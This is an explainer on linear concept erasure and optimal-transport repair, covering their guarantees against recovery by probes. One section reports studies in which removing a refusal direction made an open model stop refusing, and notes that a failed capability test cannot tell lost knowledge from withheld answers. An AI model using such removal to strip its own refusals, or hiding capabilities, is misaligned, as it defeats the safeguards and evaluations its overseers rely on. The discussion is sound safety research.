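# Linear and distributional concept removal: what each guarantees against recovery, and what follows for safety behaviors

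## What does it mean to remove a concept from a model, and to guarantee it?

Concept erasure means editing a trained model's internal state so that it no longer reveals a chosen property of the input. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness, such as keeping a screening tool from using an applicant's gender, and for interpretability, where they delete a property to see what the model can no longer do. A related method called repair, which came from work on discrimination, shifts the data of different groups until the groups look alike. Both methods come with mathematical guarantees. They are also appealing for AI safety, because a model's refusal to help with a dangerous request, or its lack of a dangerous skill, is presumably related to its internal representations. Whether the guarantees apply in those cases depends on what "removed" means.

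For each input, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, a vector called the representation (or activation), which the next layer works from. A concept is a labeled property of the input that someone wants to remove from the representation. Much of the field uses gender in biographies as an example. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, spanning twenty-eight occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's job from the text. They took the gender labels from the pronouns, so the concept here is strictly the gender that the pronouns indicate.

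De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in a job classifier by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", but this helped only a little. They compare the deletion to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which hides the candidate but not the sound of her shoes. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified the job for women than for men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the job. For their neural network, the correlation was 0.82 with the deleted words included and 0.74 without them.

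An eraser is a function that edits the representation vector instead of the text, ideally so that the vector still predicts the job but no longer predicts the gender. To test an eraser, researchers train a probe, a classifier that tries to predict the concept from the edited vector. If the probe does no better than a constant guess, the eraser has worked, at least against that probe. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) applied an eraser to representations from BERT, an early language model. Gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance on this dataset, while a job classifier still got about 74% right.

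### The data-processing inequality

Write X for the representation and Z for the concept. The class-conditional distributions are the distributions of X among inputs that share one value of Z. Here there are two of them, and one can picture a cloud of vectors for the women's biographies and another for the men's. If the clouds differ in any way at all, in position or spread or shape, then X carries some information about Z. Mutual information measures how much:

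I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about gender, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty after seeing it. With equal numbers of women and men, H(Z) is one bit. If every representation put the odds at nine to one for one gender or the other, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent, meaning that the two clouds coincide. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the concept.

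Removing a concept is easy if nothing else has to be kept, since a function that outputs random noise does this. The difficulty is keeping everything else. Chowdhury and colleagues show, for finite sets of representations, that a perfectly erased vector can retain at most H(X | Z) bits about the original representation X, which is the information in X that the concept Z does not account for.

Mutual information earns its place here through one theorem, the data-processing inequality. Suppose a model computes some output Y from X alone. Then

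I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X)

and this holds for any computation whatsoever. The proof is short. Someone who holds X can run the computation herself, so handing her Y as well adds nothing: X and Y together are worth exactly what X is worth. But the pair is also worth at least as much as Y on its own, because she could always throw X away. So Y is worth at most what X is worth. When the mutual information is zero the point is even plainer, since two identical clouds, pushed through the same function, come out identical.

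If an eraser makes one layer's representation of the biographies independent of gender, then everything the model computes from that representation alone is also independent of gender. This includes the later layers, the job prediction, and the output of any probe trained on them.

The guarantee covers recovery from the erased representation alone, not from that representation combined with other information. Suppose someone flips a coin and stores the true gender bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The stored bit is independent of gender, but anyone who also knows how the coin landed can recover the gender. In a network, the extra information could come from the representation of another word in the same text, or from any path that bypasses the eraser. Simai and colleagues use this fact deliberately. Their decoder takes the erased representation and a gender label and rebuilds the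 original vector, or, given the other label, a counterpart for the other gender.

The inequality also does not help us analyze observers with limited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define the usable information in X for a given family of probes as how much lower the expected log loss is for the family's best probe on X than for the best constant prediction. They give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the ciphertext is as informative as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it. A practical text classifier gets almost no information from the ciphertext but plenty from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build a broader theory on the same observation, that what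 counts as random or structured depends on the observer's computing power.

Neural network layers can do what decryption does in the example. A linear probe may fail at layer ten and succeed at layer eleven because of a nonlinear computation between them. The concept can sometimes be recovered even without such a computation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022) studies representations from which no log-linear classifier (logistic regression and its multiclass version) can recover the concept, and examines what happens when another log-linear classifier is trained on them for a different task. If that task has two classes, the new classifier's predictions cannot leak the concept under certain assumptions, but if it has more than two, such as predicting one of twenty-eight occupations, they can leak it completely. Xu and colleagues show that when the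 representation is independent of the concept, no family of probes can extract any usable information about it.

### Who might recover the information

Whether a concept counts as removed depends on who is trying to recover it. The mildest case is someone who fits a linear probe, which scores an input by a weighted sum of the entries of its representation. Linear guardedness means that no such probe beats a constant guess under a convex loss such as cross-entropy. LEACE, an eraser from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), achieves this with an exact formula. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that linear guardedness does not make the representation independent of the concept. It also does not protect against nonlinear predictors. For example, if the women's vectors were scattered widely around some center and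 the men's were clustered tightly around the same center, a probe that measures distance from the center would tell them apart.

Stopping an adversary who can fit any probe is harder, and requires the model's representation to be statistically independent of the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) treats guarding against all adversaries as the field's goal and finds that earlier methods are still vulnerable to nonlinear ones. Independence is hard to test because an experimenter can try only finitely many probes. If they all fail, the concept may be gone or may just be harder to find.

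Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain its weights. Retraining changes the function that produces the representation, which a probe takes as fixed. The biography still enters the model with all its pronouns, and independence at layer ten of the present model limits only what one can compute from that layer's output. It doesn't limit what layers one to nine could produce with different weights, or what one could compute from a copy of the model after deleting the eraser. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't protect against someone who can change the model, who is often the main concern for safety.

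A guarantee should therefore specify who is trying to recover the concept, and from what data. An early paper on repair, *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), specifies both. It describes an employer, Alice, whose algorithm decides whom to hire, and an auditor, Bob, who tries to predict the applicants' protected attribute, such as race, from the rest of the dataset D. If he cannot, the algorithm is "fair with respect to Bob on D". The dataset matters as much as Bob does, because an eraser that merges the two clouds for web biographies may not merge them for cover letters. Estimates of usable information are limited in the same way because, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, they assume that the probe is fitted and scored on data from the same distribution.

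Guarantees also differ in whether they concern the population or only the sample, meaning the particular biographies used to fit the eraser. The difference is usually tolerable for averages, because one can equalize the two sample averages exactly, and with enough data the population averages will be close. It is more serious for whole distributions. In any finite sample where no two vectors are the same, a lookup table gives everyone's gender perfectly, so independence only makes sense as a claim about the population, which nobody observes. Xu and colleagues prove that for probe families of limited complexity, the sample estimate of usable information approaches the population value, with an error that typically shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. Unrestricted mutual information is much harder to estimate. Simai and colleagues state that their theorem describes a representation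 that attains population-level independence and perfect reconstruction, and they do not claim that training on finite data achieves both.

### Information and behavior

Everything so far concerns the information someone could extract from a representation, not what the model does. By the data-processing inequality, if the concept is absent from the representation, no behavior computed from that representation can depend on it. But the biographies show that a representation can still contain the concept even when the model's behavior doesn't depend on it.

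Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a language model to predict occupations on data with equal numbers of women and men in each job. This reduced one measure of bias, the correlation between the classifier's gender gap and the share of women in a job, to 0.32, from 0.76 with ordinary training data. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation rose to 0.70, because the language model still contained the gender information. Their measure of how easily a probe extracts gender was only slightly lower than after ordinary training, at 3.57 compared with 4.12.

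Refusal has a similar structure. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a chat model's representations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. In a test described in their own summary of the work, they appended a question to a harmless request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" otherwise. The answer flipped to "Certainly" when they pushed the representation along the harmfulness direction, but generally stayed "No" when they pushed it along the refusal direction, although the same push on an ordinary request tends to produce a refusal. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on how it represented their harmfulness.

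Other models show similar results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The refusal rate dropped from 0.25 to zero, while the score on moral judgments hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75) and a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy. We can't conclude much from the size of the effect, because this is a single model that refused only a quarter of the time to begin with. The separation between refusal and moral knowledge looks better supported. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the direction for harm and the change that accompanies refusal are close to perpendicular at every layer. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple the two directions.

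Zhao and colleagues also found that a model refused some harmless requests even though it represented them as harmless, so a refusal need not reflect how the model represents the request. The same caution applies to skills. A model that fails a test on culturing a pathogen may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped giving it, and the wrong answers look the same in both cases.

The two safety goals therefore have rather different requirements. Removing a dangerous capability requires removing information, but refusal is a behavior we want to preserve, and it depends on information about harm. If an eraser made a representation fully independent of harmfulness, and the model's answers depended only on that representation, then by the data-processing inequality the model would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

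### Two lineages

Erasure began with word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language systems assigned to words. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction in them and projected it out. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues made this iterative by fitting a linear gender classifier, projecting out whatever it uses, and repeating. A version framed as a game against a linear adversary followed in 2022, then LEACE in 2023, and more recent work such as Obliviator targets nonlinear probes. Repair began with a legal case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that a hiring rule could be illegal because of its unequal effect by race, even if it never mentioned race. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rule of thumb that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is at most 80% of another's, and Feldman and colleagues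 restated it in terms of prediction. Suppose an employer selects 40% of minority applicants and 50% of the rest. Someone who guesses "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else is wrong about 40% of the minority applicants and 50% of the others, a balanced error rate of 45%, where chance is 50%. Unequal selection thus gives some information about group membership, and the remedy was to alter the data until nobody could predict the group from it. Later statisticians, among them Gordaliza and colleagues in 2019, did this with optimal transport, moving each group's distribution onto a common target such as a barycenter, which is a kind of average of the distributions.

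## What does linear erasure guarantee?

Linear erasure makes the means of two groups of vectors equal, while repair tries to make their whole distributions match. Equal means are enough to prevent recovery by someone who can fit only linear probes. They are also necessary, because some linear probe can exploit any difference between the means. The guarantee is exact, but it holds only for the layer and data used to measure the means.

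### The theorem

Write a linear probe's score as b + Wx, where x is the representation, W holds the weights and b is a constant. A loss function grades the score against the true label. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the score, such as cross-entropy or squared error. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever the convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
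- Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every value z of the concept.
- Every entry of X has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class. The paper calls this statistical parity.

To see why equal means defeat the probe, take any linear probe and look at the women's biographies alone. They all have the same label, so the loss on them depends only on the score, and it is a convex function of it. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The probe's average loss on the women is therefore at least its loss at their average score. Because the probe is linear, their average score is just the score of their mean vector. The same goes for the men. If the two means coincide, then

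E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W E[X], Z)]

The score on the right no longer depends on the biography, so the right side is the loss of a constant guess. Every linear probe therefore does at least as badly as some constant guess, so none does better than the best constant guess.

For the converse, cross-entropy alone is enough. Let p be the share of women, and start from the best constant guess, which gives every biography the probability p of being a woman's. Now give the probe a small weight vector w. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w, at w = 0, is

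E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the women's and men's means, and Z is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the means differ, this derivative isn't zero, and a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. So if no linear probe can improve on the constant guess, the means must be equal. The same line shows that zero covariance and equal means are one condition. Parity follows because the average score of a class is the score of its mean.

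The theorem concerns expected convex loss, though, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that along some axis all the men sit at 0, 90% of the women sit at 1, and the other 10% sit at −9. Both means are 0, but the rule "woman if above one half" correctly classifies all the men and 90% of the women. A logistic regression fitted to these data would learn a weight of zero and miss this linear rule. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) pointed out that outliers make such cases possible for an eraser that equalizes means. "Statistical parity" has the same limit: the average scores are equal, but the shares of women and men above a cutoff may differ.

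He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, make a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and in the example above the axis itself scores 0.9. They also warn against the common audit of fitting an eraser and then a logistic probe on the same data. The probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so the test is no evidence about new data. On new data the means no longer match exactly. When the original signal is strong, the squared gap between them, measured after rescaling so that all directions have equal variance, is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of entries in the representation and n is the number of examples used to fit the eraser.

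If erasure leaves a probe with even a very small advantage in loss over a constant guess, the probe can still predict the concept with perfect accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* describes such a probe, which always gives the correct gender a probability just above one half.

### Direction ablation and LEACE

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix. Its effect on the covariance with the label is easy to compute:

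Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ

Here Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance matrix, which lists the covariance of each entry of X with the label. By the theorem, the erased representation is linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. For the biographies, Σ_XZ is a single vector that points along δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two class means. So P must send δ to zero but can act arbitrarily on the other directions. Erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

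The simplest eraser that meets the condition is direction ablation along δ. Let u be δ scaled to length one. Then

r(x) = x − (u · x)u

subtracts from x its component along u. Applied to δ itself, the linear part returns δ − δ = 0, and the class means coincide. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head* introduced this eraser under the name Mean Projection. Wherever δ was the true difference in means, this one subtraction gives every guarantee in the theorem.

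Linear erasure guarantees nothing at other layers or on other inputs. At another layer, the class means differ by a different vector δ′, at an angle θ to u. Ablating u there leaves a difference of length ‖δ′‖ sin θ, which is half of ‖δ′‖ when θ is 30 degrees. By the converse of the guarantee, any nonzero difference lets some linear probe beat a constant guess. Another set of inputs also has its own difference in means, so ablating u can leave a difference there too. Experiments on refusal often subtract one direction at every layer. This can void the guarantee even at the layer where the researchers measured the direction, because the earlier subtractions change the vectors that arrive there.

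Direction ablation also changes the representation more than necessary. *LEACE* shows this with four points in two dimensions. The first entry X₁ and the label Z are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the second entry is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + Z. The points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with label −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ points along the second axis and ablation sets X₂ to zero. This moves (1, 2) and (−1, −2) by 2 each and leaves the other two points where they are, for a mean squared edit of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

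X₁ helps predict X₂ but not the label, so one can replace X₂ with X₁ instead of zero. The points then land on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with one point from each class at each location. Each point moves by exactly 1, so the mean squared edit is 1. Both erasers move points along δ, but by different amounts. Ablation moves each point by its full X₂ value, while the better eraser moves it by the least-squares prediction of the label, which here is X₂ − X₁ and equals Z exactly.

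LEACE is the general version of the better eraser, and it works in three steps. First, subtract the mean and whiten: multiply by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X, so that every direction has variance one and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. (If some directions have no variance at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) The label's covariance with the whitened data is WΣ_XZ. Second, project the whitened data onto the directions that WΣ_XZ spans, which isolates the part correlated with the label. Third, unwhiten this part by multiplying by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, and subtract it from the original vector:

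r(x) = x − W⁺ P_c W (x − E[X])

where P_c is the projection from the second step.

Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. Each entry of the centered vector is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates. These coordinates can be chosen so that the first few span the directions correlated with the label and the rest are uncorrelated with it. Linear guardedness requires the weights on the first few to be zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, changing any weight adds the square of the change to the mean squared distance, so the smallest edit leaves the remaining weights unchanged. This holds for each entry of x separately, so the same eraser is optimal however the entries are weighted when measuring distance.

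When Belrose and colleagues erased eighteen part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP, the iterative method from 2020, removed 360 dimensions over twenty rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always naming the most common tag.

Knowing each example's label at the time of erasure allows an even smaller edit. Oracle LEACE subtracts the mean of the example's class and adds the overall mean. This gives every class the same mean without changing the shape of its distribution.

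### What happens after a nonlinear layer

If two classes have equal means, their means remain equal after any further linear map, but may not after a nonlinear layer. Suppose the women's biographies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so this representation is linearly guarded without any erasure. A layer with two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The two outputs sum to 2 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a linear probe on this layer can classify every biography correctly.

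An ordinary classifier can also supply the nonlinearity, which causes the leak through many-class predictions in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. For the same four clusters, a four-class classifier can have weight vectors that point into the four quadrants. Each of its scores is linear in x, and no single score reveals the gender. But the classifier outputs the class with the highest score, and that selection is nonlinear. The output identifies the quadrant, and a second linear model can predict the gender from the quadrant. The proof that two-class predictions are safe assumes simplified probes, which output one of two probabilities depending on which side of a line the input falls. Stacking a second such probe on the first gives another probe of the same kind, which the guarantee already covers.

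Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT's representations of the biographies after removing gender with RLACE, the adversarial method from 2022. They trained two linear models together. The first sorted biographies into classes that were not set in advance, and the second predicted gender from the class. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. However, the classes were optimized to reveal gender and had nothing to do with professions. Classifiers trained only to tell two professions apart revealed much less, so the experiment shows how much gender information someone could recover deliberately, which is more than an ordinary profession classifier would reveal.

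The same leak occurs in real networks without being designed. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the background (land or water) at the ninth layer of DINOv2, an image model, while training it to tell land birds from waterbirds. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could recover the background. The two background classes had matching means but different spreads, and a ReLU layer can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means.

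*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar recovery for a numerical quantity. For numerical concepts, LEACE's guarantee covers only squared error. Before erasure, a linear probe explained about 90% of the quantity's variance on held-out data, and afterward it explained essentially none. One attention sub-layer later, the quantity was nearly as easy to read as without erasure. The measurements don't show whether the network rebuilt the old representation or formed a new one. In either case, the information a linear probe needs was still present in some form at the erased layer or reached the later one by another path.

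### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer because it can become linearly readable again one layer later. The procedure fits an eraser on the input to the first layer, applies it, runs the erased vectors through that layer, fits a new eraser on the output, and continues to the last layer. Each eraser changes what the later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model would use the wrong mean vectors.

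In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested how much language models rely on part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They scrubbed this information from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured the loss in predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 for the smallest LLaMA, with seven billion parameters, and from 0.62 to 3.20 for the largest Pythia, with twelve billion. When they instead erased a random subspace of the same size at every layer, the loss was 0.69 for the LLaMA model and 0.63 for the Pythia model.

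The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly available part-of-speech information. That is probably right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Guessing words by their frequency alone, without using context, would score 2.66 on Pythia's data, and three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after scrubbing. Losing part of speech can't explain this by itself, because guessing by frequency doesn't use the next word's part of speech either, so the erasure must have damaged something else as well.

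The choice of eraser also made a large difference. When the experiment was repeated with SAL, which extends direction ablation to concepts with several classes and has the same linear guarantee, the smallest LLaMA rose to 3.24, compared with 1.73 under LEACE. But LEACE can lengthen vectors, which direction ablation never does, and in some models repeated lengthening produced numbers too large to compute with. Mixing the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix solved this. Any such mixture still satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0, so the guarantee still holds.

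Scrubbing guarantees that each layer's input is linearly guarded on data like those used for fitting. It doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the concept, because each layer contains nonlinear steps that can use information a linear probe misses. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues left open whether a model trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, and the bird experiment suggests that it can. Fel and colleagues also argue mathematically that training with a repeatedly refitted linear eraser strengthens the nonlinear encoding.

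### Keeping the task information

The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 fixes which directions the eraser must destroy and leaves open where the remaining vectors end up. LEACE uses this freedom to keep the edit small. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use it to protect a task. Let Y be a label one wants to keep, such as the occupation. Their eraser, SPLINCE, is the one with the smallest edit that satisfies both

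PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

The second equation leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. This is possible as long as the directions correlated with the task don't overlap with those correlated with the concept. If occupation and gender were correlated with the same direction, no eraser could remove one and keep the other.

The solution again whitens, projects and unwhitens:

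P = W⁺ V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ W

After whitening, the columns of U span everything perpendicular to the concept's directions. The columns of V span what the eraser keeps, which is the task's directions and everything perpendicular to both the task and the concept. The middle factor moves each whitened point along the concept's directions into the space that V spans. LEACE is the special case V = U, where this projection is orthogonal. SPLINCE allows an oblique projection so that the task's directions stay in place.

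Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is refitted on the results without regularization and under a strictly convex loss. An invertible linear map relates the two sets of erased vectors, so the new weights can compensate for the difference. Under these conditions, direction ablation, LEACE and SPLINCE are interchangeable. The choice between them matters when regularization penalizes large weights, or when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it usually does when researchers edit a language model.

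The frozen-case experiment erased gender stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models. The prompts were sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that", and the experiment measured the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for plumber, low for nurse) and a factual score (high for waiter, low for waitress). In the original Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, one extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59, and one extra point on the factual score multiplied them by 15.71. These factors became 0.85 and 12.14 under LEACE, and 0.79 and 24.27 under SPLINCE. A factor of 1 would mean no influence, so both methods slightly reversed the stereotype's effect. SPLINCE also made the model rely on the facts more than before. In Llama 3, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 under SPLINCE and to 7.68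 under LEACE. Preserving the covariance with a label evidently doesn't preserve the model's use of it, although the factual factor stayed higher under SPLINCE than under LEACE in all three models.

On the biographies, a regularized classifier had to recognize professors after gender was erased. SPLINCE's advantage in accuracy grew as the researchers strengthened the correlation between gender and profession in the training data. On Winobias, a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three Llama models, though it sometimes failed at middle layers. The researchers note that SPLINCE prioritizes preserving the task's covariance over keeping the edit small, which can badly distort the representation. They have no theory of when it should beat LEACE.

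He and colleagues identify a conflict that affects every eraser of this kind. When the task and the concept are associated, an eraser that makes the overall means equal must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly readable within some class of the task. In their hospital data, 88% of the chest X-rays with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without a tube. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lung averages 1 for patients who have one and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages 0.88 over the images with a tube and 0.11 over the rest, but linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. To make them equal and still keep the task signal, the score has to depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, for instance by being 0.77 lower whenever there is a tube. SPLINCE keeps the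 task signal by design, so it always leaves the concept linearly readable within some class when the task and the concept are associated.

The biographies show a related effect. *LEACE* uses De-Arteaga and colleagues' measure of the gender gap in how often a classifier identifies people's jobs correctly, averaged over jobs. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Both classifiers used the same guarded representation, so the guarantee did not determine how equally they treated women and men in the same job.

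He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes the means separately within each class of the task. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and the tube remained about as hard to predict within each diagnosis as before. However, the overall means differ again, so a linear probe can infer the tube from signs of the diagnosis.

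## What does optimal-transport repair guarantee?

Even when classes have equal means, a nonlinear probe or a network's next layer can tell them apart by any difference in spread or shape. Optimal-transport repair removes those differences too, by giving every class the same distribution. If the repair is complete, no probe beats chance on the repaired data, and every decision based on those data alone selects the same share of each class. If it is only partial, the data can still reveal the class of every example, even after moving nine-tenths of the way to a common distribution.

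### Unequal decisions reveal the group

Feldman and colleagues measure a decision's disparate impact by dividing the share of the minority group it selects by the share of the majority group it selects. The 80 percent rule flags a ratio of 0.8 or less. The mathematics doesn't depend on the rule's legal status, which may soon change. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines behind the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that by August the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had proposed rescinding the guidelines.

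The guess from the earlier hiring example, "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else, is wrong about a share a of the minority and a share 1 − b of the majority, so its balanced error rate is

(a + 1 − b)/2 = 1/2 − (b − a)/2

If the ratio a/b is at most 0.8, then b is at least 1.25a, so b − a is at least a/4 and the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − a/8. If an employer computed the decisions from the applicants' other attributes, then the guess of an applicant's group also depends only on those attributes, so they can be used to predict the group at least this well.

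The converse also holds, because an employer with a predictor whose error is this low could hire exactly the people it labels "majority", which would produce disparate impact. If nobody can predict the group from the data, no algorithm that uses only those data can have disparate impact, so an auditor can clear an employer without seeing the hiring algorithm.

The link is weak for decisions that select few people. An employer who selects 2% of the minority and 4% of the majority has a ratio of 0.5, far below the cutoff, yet the guess above still has a balanced error rate of 49%. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants whom it doesn't hire, which lowers a. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, separate the two measures. The difference b − a is exactly one minus twice the balanced error rate.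 The ratio corresponds to an error rate with unequal weights: a decision has a ratio of at least 0.8 exactly when

(4/9)(1 − b) + (5/9)a ≥ 4/9

Predictability, in the balanced sense, is therefore about the difference between selection rates and only indirectly about their ratio.

### Averaging the quantile functions

For a single numerical attribute, Feldman and colleagues repair the data by rank. A group's quantile function takes a rank between 0 and 1 and returns the value at that rank, so that 1/2 returns the group's median. Their repair finds each person's rank within the group and replaces the value with the average of the two groups' values at that rank. (With more than two groups, it uses the median of the groups' values.)

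They illustrate this with invented SAT scores. The women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they hold the same rank within their groups and both receive the average of their scores, 625. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, and a score of 625 gives no information about whether a woman or a man earned it. The repair preserves the order of applicants within each group, so an employer can still pick the stronger ones.

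When there are several attributes, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, and the guarantee no longer covers the attributes taken together. In the four-cluster example from the discussion of nonlinear layers, the women's vectors were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's were at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate is +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, so repairing the coordinates one by one changes nothing, and their product still identifies everyone's gender.

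### Transport maps and the barycenter

Repairing all the attributes together requires a substitute for rank, which optimal transport provides. Let ν₀ and ν₁ be the distributions of the men's and women's vectors. A transport map from ν₀ to ν₁ is a function T such that if X has distribution ν₀, then T(X) has distribution ν₁. Many maps do this, and the optimal one minimizes the average squared distance between X and T(X). The square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance, W₂(ν₀, ν₁).

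In one dimension, the optimal map matches equal ranks, so the SAT repair is a special case. In higher dimensions, Brenier's theorem guarantees a unique optimal map if the starting distribution has a density and both distributions have finite variance. That map is the gradient of a convex function, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an increasing function.

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, by del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), uses these maps to repair many attributes at once. (The version published in 2019 is the paper by Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues.) Its target is the Wasserstein barycenter. If p is the share of women, this is the distribution ν that minimizes

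(1 − p)W₂²(ν₀, ν) + pW₂²(ν₁, ν)

For two groups, a single transport map T is enough to find the barycenter. T pairs each man's vector x with a vector T(x) in the women's cloud, and total repair moves both to the point (1 − p)x + pT(x), where p is the women's share of the data. This makes the two clouds coincide. When the groups are equal in size, the point is the midpoint between x and T(x).

On the four clusters, each of the women's points is at distance 2 from both of the men's points, so both pairings are optimal. One pairs (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1), which gives the midpoints (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Half of each group ends up at each midpoint. Total repair moves every point by 1, whereas a linear eraser would have left these data unchanged. After total repair, no function of the new points can separate women from men.

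The repair uses a different map for each group, so applying it requires knowing each example's label. In practice, it also requires estimating the maps from a finite sample. What follows assumes that the labels and both distributions are known exactly.

### The best possible probe

Del Barrio and colleagues express the lowest error that any classifier can reach in terms of total variation distance. The proof takes a few lines. A classifier that labels every vector "woman" or "man" amounts to a set A, the vectors that it labels "woman". It errs on the men inside A and on the women outside it, so

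balanced error rate = ½[ν₀(A) + 1 − ν₁(A)] = ½ − ½[ν₁(A) − ν₀(A)]

The best classifier makes the difference ν₁(A) − ν₀(A) as large as possible. But the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event is the definition of total variation distance, TV. Hence

lowest balanced error rate = ½[1 − TV(ν₀, ν₁)]

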